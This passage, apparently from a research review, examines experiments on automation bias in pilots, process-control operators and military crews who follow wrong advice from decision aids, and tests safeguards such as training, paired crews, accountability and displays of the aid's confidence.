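The pilots' own answers are evidence against the view that they shut down the engine as a precaution against an unlikely fire. They could have given that reason, but they said that an unconfirmed message did not justify a shutdown, and most of them remembered confirmation that did not exist. Aviation Today suggests another explanation, that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own grasp of them rather than suspect an equipment fault. That would still be a failure to verify, but it would come from a lack of confidence rather than too much faith in the computer.

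The shutdown by itself is weak evidence of automation bias, because a careful pilot might have done the same. The evidence is stronger when the shutdown is considered together with the standard the pilots said they followed and their false memories. An experiment could have avoided much of this argument by using an alert whose recommended response was clearly dangerous if the alert was wrong. Research on aircraft icing came closer to doing this.

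### Wrong advice about ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail changes the airflow and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose, but if the horizontal tail stalls, the pilot should generally pull back. A pilot who misdiagnoses the stall can therefore make the situation worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested aids for this diagnosis on 27 commercial pilots, nine in each of three groups. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the procedure in more detail. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight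 with ice on the tail and four with none. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time.

The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so the pilots had some independent evidence of where the ice was. This evidence was harder to use than an engine gauge. Bragg and colleagues report a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93 per cent of the 386 respondents relied mainly on looking for ice. Few respondents mentioned other signs, such as a loss of airspeed or unusual adjustments by the autopilot. Pilots cannot see the tail from their seats, and at night they may see little of the wings. Only about 6 per cent of the 6,407 pilots surveyed responded, so the percentage may not represent the profession, but many pilots in the simulator were probably unused to diagnosing ice by feel. Jovchevski and colleagues propose that an error should count as automation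 bias only if the expert was able to recognise the evidence as contradictory. By that standard, not all of the pilots' errors would count.

Pilots stalled in 30.00 per cent of cases without an aid, 18.08 per cent with an aid that gave correct information, and 88.89 per cent with one that gave wrong information. Wrong information was especially harmful when it came from a command display or when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

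On these figures, such an aid would reduce the total number of stalls only if it were right more than about 83 per cent of the time. Correct information lowers the stall rate by 11.92 percentage points, while wrong information raises it by 58.89 points, so each wrong output cancels the benefit of nearly five correct ones. If the aid is right in a proportion p of cases, the overall stall rate is 18.08p + 88.89(1 − p). This equals the unaided rate of 30.00 when p = 58.89 ÷ 70.81, or about 0.83.

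| How often the aid is right | Expected stall rate | Compared with no aid (30.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39.3% | 9.3 points worse |
| 80% | 32.2% | 2.2 points worse |
| 83.2% | 30.0% | About equal |
| 90% | 25.2% | 4.8 points better |
| 95% | 21.6% | 8.4 points better |
| 99% | 18.8% | 11.2 points better |

At the reliability the pilots experienced, the aid would have caused more stalls than it prevented. Skitka's aid helped students on balance, largely because it failed on only 12 events in 100.

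The calculation assumes that the aid's overall reliability would not affect how pilots respond to correct or wrong information. It probably would, because pilots would tend to trust a more reliable aid more. That matters less here because 88.89 per cent is already close to the maximum. Even if every piece of wrong information led to a stall, the break-even point would rise only to about 85 per cent.

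The unaided stall rate has a greater effect on how accurate the aid must be, and it comes from nine pilots. If they had stalled in 25 per cent of cases, the aid would need to be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they had stalled in 35 per cent, about 76 per cent would be enough. Pilots who stall less often without an aid therefore need a more accurate one. The percentages are also less exact than their two decimal places suggest. Bragg and colleagues do not specify whether they count pilots or approaches, or whether they combine the two kinds of display. The rate of 88.89 per cent is eight ninths, rounded, so it could come from a small number of cases.

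The break-even point would also be higher for a command display in unfamiliar icing, where wrong information did the most damage. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may still be preferable when a pilot must respond at once, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. That advice is hard to apply to an imminent stall, which is urgent and dangerous. The team also planned to display the system's current reliability so that pilots would know when to be wary.

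### Failure rates in experiments and in service

All these aids failed far more often than an airline would accept. Skitka's students met a failure roughly every five and a half minutes. The icing aid was wrong three times in ten, and even the better automation in the 1993 experiment missed an eighth of the engine faults. Experimenters need frequent failures because they cannot pay pilots to spend years in a simulator until a rare one occurs.

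It is unclear whether these experiments overstate or understate automation bias in real cockpits. Repeated errors give pilots a reason to check an aid, so the experiments may underestimate how much they rely on one that has never failed them. Participants also know they are being studied, and airline pilots are used to instructors planting faults in simulators, which may make them more alert. On the other hand, nobody will die in a simulator, so a pilot might shut down an engine there with less thought than over the sea with passengers aboard.

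The icing results suggest that exposure to errors does not by itself make pilots cautious enough. Pilots with an aid received wrong information repeatedly during their 20 approaches, and a stall was an unmistakable sign that something had gone wrong. They still stalled in most cases where the information was wrong. But perhaps they could not tell after a stall whether the aid had misled them or they had handled the aircraft badly.

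The number of errors that get through depends on how often the aid is wrong as well as how often its user misses the errors. If an aid is wrong once in 10,000 uses and its user misses half of the errors, one error gets through in 20,000 uses. If another aid is wrong once in ten uses and its user misses only a fifth of the errors, one gets through in 50 uses. The second user checks better but lets through 400 times as many errors over the same number of uses. A high miss rate in a simulator is therefore not enough reason for an employer to reject an aid, nor is a professional's duty to check enough to make a poor aid safe.

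## Experiments on process control and military decision aids

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated plant in which operators had to click on a reading to see it. The computer logged every click, so the researchers knew which readings a person had opened before accepting the aid's advice. In most of the experiments with pilots, researchers could only infer this from errors or from what the pilots said afterwards.

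### The simulated life-support plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the plant as a small-scale version of what control-room operators supervise. It regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in an imaginary space capsule, and normally runs by itself. Nine faults can occur, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor. When one does, a master alarm turns red, and the operator must work out the cause and order the matching repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected system by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the alarm stays red and the operator must continue the manual work.

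The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute. These extra tasks give operators a reason to spend less time checking. In the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, participants neglected the gauges only when they had other work to do.

An automated aid diagnoses the cause of each fault. The simplest version gives only the diagnosis, a second version also lists the actions to take, and the most automated version carries out the whole repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, the operator opens tank levels, flow readings or history graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds.

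The researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm each fault. The simplest faults need two readings and others need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two adjustments to the plant, because two different causes produce the same readings until the operator intervenes. The verification score is the share of these steps that a person completes between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who opens three readings out of four scores 75 per cent. The score does not measure whether people took in the readings they opened.

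### The first wrong diagnosis

The participants in the first experiment were 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation. They trained in one four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a written test on the faults. Fourteen students used each version of the aid, and 14 had no aid. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they must check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Over two hours the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed a 19th.

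Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Fisher's exact test gives about a 2 per cent probability of a gap this wide arising by chance if the aid made no difference. This evidence is much stronger than that from the comparison of paper and electronic checklists, and it shows that the aid, rather than the difficulty of the fault, caused most of the errors.

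The students were still better off with the aid. They diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for students working alone. Even with the aid's wrong diagnosis included, they were right about 98 per cent of the time. If people accept every correct diagnosis and catch 57 per cent of wrong ones, such an aid improves on unaided work when it is right more than about 79 per cent of the time. The threshold for the aircraft icing aid was similar, at 83 per cent. Both calculations assume that people would treat a less reliable aid the same way, which is doubtful here because the students had not yet seen it fail.

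The degree of automation made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. In groups of 14, six followed it with the simplest aid, seven with the version that listed actions and five with the most automated one. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The design may also explain the result, because all three versions presented the same diagnosis in the same way and differed only in what they did next. In the icing experiment, by contrast, one display showed where the ice was and the other showed the pilot what to do.

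The most automated aid had other drawbacks. Its users accepted correct diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds rather than 28, and on the hardest faults they tended to skip the adjustments needed to tell two causes apart. After the researchers removed the aid, students who had used the simpler versions controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated version did slightly worse. This problem of manual skill would remain even if they checked every diagnosis.

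### Readings opened but not absorbed

Skipping checks explains only some of the errors. On average, students with an aid completed more than 90 per cent of the necessary steps when its diagnoses were correct. When the aid was wrong, 11 of the 18 students who followed it had opened every reading they needed to find the mistake.

Manzey and colleagues looked at how long the students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error spent longer than usual, while those who missed it spent about the same time as they had on correct diagnoses. The researchers suggested a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people keep up the routine of checking but stop paying attention to what they find. The timing alone does not establish this, because students who noticed the error could have spent longer simply because they stopped to examine it.

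A second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested the idea more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis:

- six had not opened all the necessary readings;
- four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen;
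- one had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four students who could not report the readings correctly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble remembering what they had opened. The airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been present were interviewed after the flight. The students answered immediately, so they had less time to reconstruct a memory, although they already knew which diagnosis they had accepted.

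*Misuse of automation*, a conference report on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that in earlier Berlin studies up to half of those who followed wrong advice had also opened all the information they needed to check it. This behaviour fits neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias, because they opened the contrary evidence without taking it in. It also shows the limits of requiring a second reading, since an employer auditing the log would find that these students had complied. But the questionnaire evidence comes from only four people, too few to estimate how common the problem is.

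### Experience with the aid and loss of sleep

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid before the final test. Half saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some then saw it give five correct diagnoses and others saw it give 20.

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Those who saw an early failure also checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session, completing 97 per cent of the necessary steps on correct diagnoses, against 92 per cent for the others. Their stated trust in the aid gradually recovered, but they kept checking as thoroughly. Trainers can plant such failures, though a single session cannot show whether the effect would last for months.

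A longer run of correct diagnoses did not produce more errors. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that complacency grows steadily with each success. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that 20 correct diagnoses in two hours are a poor substitute for years of service.

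The Berlin group expected tired operators to check less, and tested this on 32 engineering students. Each worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and their order varied between students. When the aid's diagnosis was correct, sleep-deprived students completed 97 per cent of the necessary checks, against 92 per cent by day, and took about three seconds longer per diagnosis. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

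The students may have been compensating for their tiredness, or staying busy to keep awake. The extra checking slowed their responses to the secondary task. The comparison of errors is harder to interpret, because everyone who met the wrong diagnosis by day had first used the aid while sleep-deprived, and everyone who met it at night had first used it when rested. This order could have affected their habits. The evidence for the increase in checking is stronger, because the researchers measured it in the same people under both conditions.

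| Condition | Students | Wrong diagnosis on the test fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| Aid's first failure, three versions combined | 42 | 18 (43%) |
| Aid's first failure, most automated version | 44 | 9 (20%) |
| Aid's second failure, most automated version | 44 | 2 (5%) |
| Aid's first failure, by day | 16 | 7 (44%) |
| Aid's first failure, after more than 20 hours awake | 16 | 1 (6%) |

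Two earlier Berlin experiments, with 24 participants each, extend the range. In one, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 per cent did. The rate evidently depends on details of the task and the preparation, so no single figure describes how often people accept a first error, even among similar participants using versions of the same simulation.

In the sleep-loss experiment, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had mostly skipped checks. Those who made the error by day had opened only 62 per cent of the necessary readings on average, while the nine who avoided it had opened them all. In the 2012 experiments, about half or more of those who made the error had opened all the necessary readings. The two causes of error therefore seem to vary in importance between groups, so a remedy for skipped checks would have worked better in some of these experiments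 than in others.

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, an American team, studied the effect of time of day without depriving people of sleep. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, they tested 49 people on the Berlin simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group again inspected the plant more often before the first wrong diagnosis and took more steps to check that diagnosis, but their repairs were not significantly more accurate. They had trained for about an hour, compared with more than four hours in Berlin, so they may not have known how to interpret what they found.

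### Wrong advice and missing advice

Clegg and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of correct repair orders divided by all the orders a person sent. Accuracy averaged 0.89 when the aid was right, 0.17 the first time it was wrong, and 0.66 later, when it was unavailable. A person who tried two repairs before finding the correct one would score a third, so the 0.17 does not mean that 83 per cent of people followed the aid. Everyone also met the wrong diagnosis before the missing one, and by the
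time the aid was unavailable they had more practice and reason to be suspicious, so 0.17 and 0.66 are not cleanly comparable.

A separate experiment avoided this problem by testing wrong advice and missing advice on different people. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had two groups use a faultless aid for several trials of a process-control simulation. The aid then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and disappeared for the other. A third group worked without an aid throughout. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer to diagnose the fault, but their accuracy fell only modestly.

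Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency, and conclude that automation bias is the more serious problem. They recommend that an aid show when its advice is less certain. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. The visible loss of an aid prompts its user to take over, especially if an alarm still signals the fault, as it did in the later experiment by Clegg and colleagues. Missing advice might do far more harm when users get no such prompt. Air traffic controllers get none when their conflict detector stays silent, and the Royal Majesty's officers did not notice that they had lost their satellite position.

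Experience with one kind of automation failure may not protect people from another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that participants who had experienced missed alarms in training made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors. They had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm, but apparently did not infer that its diagnoses could also be wrong.

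### The Idaho experiments

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, ran two experiments to help designers decide how much of a future reactor to automate. Because simulators of such reactors were scarce, the researchers invented a chemical plant for participants to run. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), participants heated water, mixed it with a fictitious chemical and supplied two customers, while keeping seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits.

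The researchers compared four arrangements, in which participants ran the plant by hand, approved actions the computer proposed, delegated whole sections of the plant to the computer, or watched the plant run automatically. The first experiment involved 101 psychology students, who spent about an hour on the task. Many lost control of the plant and never regained it. The experiment showed no difference between approving proposals and delegating sections.

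For the second experiment, Le Blanc and colleagues recruited 16 of the laboratory's employees, aged 19 to 63, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the task over five sessions. Before the trials began, they each had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. The researchers then changed what the customers wanted, or made a pump lose flow without any direct indication. They measured how many seconds the plant spent outside its limits in the following minute.

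| Arrangement | After a routine change | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 8.0 s | 5.8 s |
| Computer proposes, person approves | 6.7 s | 7.0 s |
| Person delegates sections | 2.2 s | 11.9 s |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 s | 16.7 s |

More automation improved routine work but worsened the response to faults. The researchers had hoped that letting people choose what to delegate would keep the benefits of automation without worsening their response to faults, but after a fault this led to worse performance than having people approve the computer's proposals.

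These results concern how people handled faults, and participants never received wrong advice from the plant. Slow responses under automatic control could reflect complacency, but some of the delay may have come from having to switch the faulty pump to manual before adjusting it. Participants also varied widely. After a fault, the best participant let the plant stray for an average of 2 seconds and the worst for 35. The worst participant also had 23 safety shutdowns after faults, roughly half the total for all 16 people, so the differences in shutdowns between the four arrangements are weak evidence about a typical operator.

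With practice, the average time outside the limits after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of trials to 8.1 on the fourth, with no sign of levelling off, even though everyone had passed the initial test of competence. The drop in performance that Le Blanc and colleagues measured with automation therefore partly reflects inexperience, and people with years in a control room might show a smaller drop.

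### From students to licensed operators

None of these experiments tested a licensed plant crew. Le Blanc and colleagues wrote in 2015 that trained operators were hard to recruit, and proposed further experiments with working nuclear operators in full-scale control-room simulators. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who would use such aids. The Berlin training was thorough for a laboratory study, but it consisted of a few hours of instruction and a test, which is very different from qualifying to run a reactor.

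Licensed operators have several advantages over the student in Berlin. They know their plant well enough to find some wrong diagnoses implausible before checking anything, they follow written procedures that call for a second measurement, and they work in crews, whereas the student had nobody to ask.

Other differences favour the students. They had heard a warning about the aid shortly before using it, a red alarm announced every fault, and they could open the readings they needed with a click. Their aid had worked for no more than a few hours. The readings in the 2012 experiments always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, whereas real readings can be ambiguous, as the high pipe temperature was at Three Mile Island.

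The error rates from Berlin and Idaho should not be applied to nuclear or chemical plants. The experiments are much better evidence of how errors can happen. People can know that an aid is fallible, understand how to check it, open the right readings and still accept a wrong answer. Licensed operators have the same limits of attention, and experienced controllers missed a conflict that they were more likely to catch without an aid. Expertise is unlikely to remove the problem altogether, but only tests with working crews can show how much it helps.

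### Military decision aids

Wrong advice had a similar effect in simulated military tasks. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared several aids in a simulated command-and-control task. According to Manzey and colleagues, all the aids improved performance when their advice was accurate, but when it was wrong, people made less accurate decisions than with no aid.

The harm was greatest when the aid recommended a specific choice instead of only organising the information. This agrees with the icing experiment, and it differs from the Berlin result probably because the Berlin aids all supplied a diagnosis. For a weapon system, it suggests that a crew may be better able to catch a mistake when the display shows an object's speed, height and path than when it identifies the object as a missile. The crew would need more time to decide, and the Patriot crews had very little.

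Some systems act unless a person stops them, as Patriot does in automatic mode. In an earlier experiment on the life-support plant, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) included an aid that carried out its repair unless the operator vetoed it. Its users spent more time checking diagnoses than operators who had to carry out the repairs themselves. But the aid gave them a fixed period in which to object, which they could not shorten by agreeing early. Manzey and colleagues also point to strong effects of practice and consider the result hard to interpret. The result is weak support for giving missile crews only a veto, since they would have to use it within seconds.

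Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, ran a much larger study with Michael Horowitz of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

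A sample of this size can reveal small differences between groups that a study of 14 students would miss. But the survey respondents were members of the public, and their general knowledge of AI differs from a crew's training on a particular radar. The pattern is a reason to suspect that a short introductory course could make people overconfident, which would be worth testing on recruits. It can't be used to estimate how often an air defence crew would accept a wrong classification.

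To measure automation bias in serving crews, researchers would need to give them realistic engagements with planted errors, and give comparable crews the same radar data without the system's classification. Hawley's account of Patriot software tests comes closest, but it includes no error rate or comparison group.

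## Tests of training, second crew members, accountability and display design

Employers usually try to prevent automation bias by adding a colleague, a rule, a training course or a better display. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on students and mostly within a day or two.

| Safeguard | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working in pairs | 144 students | No detectable effect on either kind of error |
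| An instruction to verify, or the word "Verify" on screen | The same students | No detectable effect on either kind of error |
| A briefing on automation bias | The same students | Fewer commission errors |
| Missed alarms during training | 23 engineering students | Fewer omission errors at the first failure |
| Having to justify one's performance | 25 airline pilots | No significant effect |
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | 181 people who were not pilots | Fewer errors |
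| A continually updated display of the aid's confidence | 30 instructor pilots | Fewer stalls in icing |

### A second crew member

In her final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 48 students did her desktop flight task alone and 96 did it in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for noticing events.

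The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across solo students and pairs, the average crew missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

An independent partner should have made a large difference. If each student misses 31 per cent of events independently of the other, both will miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events out of six instead of nearly two. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference that large, though it could have failed to detect a benefit of half an event per crew.

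One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched for brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The multiplication problems may also have taken up much of the second student's attention. Skitka's experiment cannot separate these explanations, because all of the second students were given the same problems.

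Airline crews should have an advantage over these student pairs, because they divide the monitoring, practise set callouts and learn to challenge each other, whereas the students had only a short briefing. Mosier and her colleagues studied the question with professional pilots in *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001). Skitka describes a companion simulator study at NASA's Ames Research Center, which appears to be this one, and reports that automation bias remained a problem in two-person crews of pilots.

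By Skitka's account, that study had no group of pilots flying alone, although it is often cited as showing that pairs of pilots do no better than individuals. Any comparison with solo pilots has to draw them from other experiments, where they faced different events. The pilots' results therefore show that a trained colleague does not eliminate the errors, but not that the colleague makes no difference. The only direct comparison of pairs with individuals comes from the students.

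### Instructions, prompts and a briefing on bias

The student experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must check every instruction. The rest were also told that they must check every instruction, and their training included an explanation that people tend to rely too much on such aids, a description of omission and commission errors, and advice on preventing them.

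| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", with a briefing on automation bias | 2.59 |

None of the three changed how many unannounced events the crews missed. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this reduced neither kind of error.

Published summaries of this research disagree about which errors the training reduced. A 1998 conference abstract says that it reduced omission errors in students. The 2000 journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick says that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka's full report, which gives the method and the averages, agrees with the journal article, so the conference abstract is probably wrong.

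The benefit of the briefing is clearest in comparison with the ordinary training. Briefed crews followed 1.25 fewer wrong instructions than crews with that training, a reduction of about a third. Skitka also reports that briefed crews did significantly better than crews who were only ordered to verify, but that gap was 0.72 errors and crews varied widely. With 32 crews in each group, a simple calculation from her averages and standard deviations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 more errors to 1.7 fewer, so the gap could be chance. The order alone may also have helped a little, since crews who received it followed 0.53 fewer wrong instructions than crews with the ordinary training, but this gap could easily be chance too.

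Even after the briefing, crews followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They knew that the gauges were always accurate, that the aid was not, and that people in their position tended to trust the aid too much. An employer who relied on such a briefing could still expect many errors.

It makes sense that omission errors were harder to reduce. An instruction from the aid prompts the user to remember the rule and check the gauge. Nothing prompts the user when the aid misses an event, so they have to keep checking the gauges while steering, mostly to find that nothing has happened. Telling people about omission errors doesn't give them more time or attention for these checks.

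### Experience of failure

Bahner and colleagues tried more practical training on the simulated life-support plant in Berlin. They warned 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during practice. The students had to write down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter then told them how well they had done.

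In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent (about eight of ten) failed to detect that fault in time, compared with 18 per cent (about two of eleven) of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. The groups were small, but Bahner and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

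The students who had experienced missed alarms had also begun to check readings more often. In the two minutes before each fault, when the aid reported nothing wrong, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Skitka's briefing had either not produced this continual checking or not produced enough of it to affect the number of missed events.

When the aid missed another alarm later in the test, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Twenty-two per cent of the students who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The warning-only group had apparently learned from their first failure what the others had learned in practice.

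The aid also missed events repeatedly for Skitka's students, but the briefing did not lower their total. The results may differ because only Bahner's students could find out what they had missed. They received feedback in practice, and in the test an undetected fault pushed the simulated cabin outside its limits. In Skitka's task, a gauge that nobody reset went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who was looking elsewhere could not tell that the aid had failed. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that people learn little from a failure they don't notice unless someone tells them about it afterwards.

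The experience of missed alarms did not make the students check the aid's diagnoses more. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. Students who caught the error had opened 89 per cent of the necessary readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed the aid.

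An earlier Berlin experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Its participants saw wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but monitored the plant no more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong. This matches the group's larger 2012 study, which also found a benefit from an early wrong diagnosis.

Trusting an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately is often sensible, because one function of a machine can be much better than another. But it makes training harder, because trainers have to stage a failure of every function that matters. A pilot who has practised with false fire warnings may be no better prepared for a real fire that triggers no warning. The Army's retraining of Patriot crews after 2003 applied the right principle, but Hawley gives no error rates for it.

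Practice that doesn't include automation failures seems to help less. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) found that longer practice at the manual task did not prevent complacency when participants later worked with automation. Such practice may help people work out the right answer themselves, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt the automation's answer.

In the missed-alarm experiment, the students learned to use the aid and took the test in the same session. The improvement could fade over months in which every alarm works. Airline pilots already return to the simulator regularly, and periodic refresher sessions might maintain the improvement. Testing this would require following people for much longer than a day.

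### Accountability

In the study with the false engine fire, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling some pilots they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to have double-checked the automation, and they made fewer errors.

The second result does not show that feeling accountable made the pilots check. The researchers looked for the relationship after the experiment, and a pilot who had just checked everything might report having felt responsible because of that. Conscientious people may also be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. If so, an employer might do better to select conscientious people than to try to make staff feel accountable by warning them that someone will review their work.

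Accountability did help in a larger experiment with 181 people who were not pilots, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses made fewer automation-related errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not reduce these errors.

So the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. A controller whose supervisor measures only how quickly she responds has a reason to accept the aid's advice at once. Accountability can also encourage reliance when following the aid is easier to defend than departing from it, as the Canadian judges and lawyers suggested about tools for predicting reoffending.

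The difference between the pilots and the non-pilots could be due to the small sample, since a study with only 25 pilots could miss a moderate effect. The pilots may also have needed no reminder that they were accountable, because they were used to instructors judging their performance in simulators and could lose their licences for serious errors in the air. But if they already felt fully accountable, this did not prevent them from making errors.

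In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) used instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others in a simulated process-control task. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid stopped working just as another fault occurred. Participants became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing faults, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. Because the aid stopped working rather than giving wrong advice, the experiment is better evidence about complacency than about commission errors.

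### Showing the aid's confidence

Skitka's "Verify" prompt was the same for correct and incorrect instructions, so it did not help students decide which ones to check. A better display would show users when an error is more likely. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea on an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on an aircraft and help pilots respond to it.

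Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw this information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

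This is the best evidence here that a safeguard works for professionals, because the participants were experienced pilots and the comparison group had the same aid. Some of the improvement may have come from pilots recovering after a wrong response rather than avoiding it. Recovery helps in icing, where a pilot may have time to try the opposite action, but would not help a missile crew that had already fired.

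The possible benefit can be estimated from Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment, in which an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would have raised the stall rate from 30 to about 39 per cent. Suppose such an aid could identify two thirds of cases in which it was right 95 per cent of the time, leaving one third in which it was right only 20 per cent of the time. If pilots used it in the first set of cases and ignored it in the rest, the expected stall rate would be:

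(2/3 × 21.6%) + (1/3 × 30.0%) = 24.4%

The same aid, with the same overall reliability, would then reduce stalls instead of increasing them. The split into 95 and 20 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that pilots would ignore all low-confidence advice. In practice, some would probably follow it.

It also assumes that the aid's confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong. Showing high confidence in wrong advice could make matters worse by persuading a doubtful user to follow it. Designers therefore have to test the confidence estimate as carefully as the advice, and in the conditions where people will use the aid.

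Another of Skitka's studies suggests that people can use such information when it is in front of them. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They generally followed whichever was more reliable and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

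Individual students differed somewhat from that average. The most common patterns were to follow either the computer or the gauges in about 12 of the 18 choices. But the students showed no general bias towards automation. The question described the contrary reading and gave its reliability, so they did not have to look for it or notice it while doing something else. A written choice therefore removes much of what makes checking difficult in a real cockpit, where nobody knows the reliability of every instrument so exactly.

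Users must also notice the confidence information. The Royal Majesty's officers overlooked a small on-screen notice that their receiver had lost its satellite position. A confidence display would need to be close to the advice it qualifies and change clearly when that advice is in doubt.

### What a verification procedure guarantees

A written rule can ensure that someone is responsible for a check and has time for it, but having the rule doesn't show how well people follow it. Bahner's students had been told to cross-check the aid, and on average they opened only about three fifths of the necessary readings.

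A record that each step took place is better but still incomplete. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have shown them it was wrong. A signature or a tick on a checklist is weaker evidence than a computer log of opened readings, because a person can sign or tick without looking at anything.

A second signature helps only to the extent that the second person catches errors the first missed. Two people who rely on the same aid are likely to miss the same errors, as the master and officers of the Royal Majesty did with their satellite receiver. To make the check independent, the second person should use a different source of information. It would probably also help if they reached a conclusion before hearing the first person's, because agreeing with a colleague takes less effort than working out an answer.

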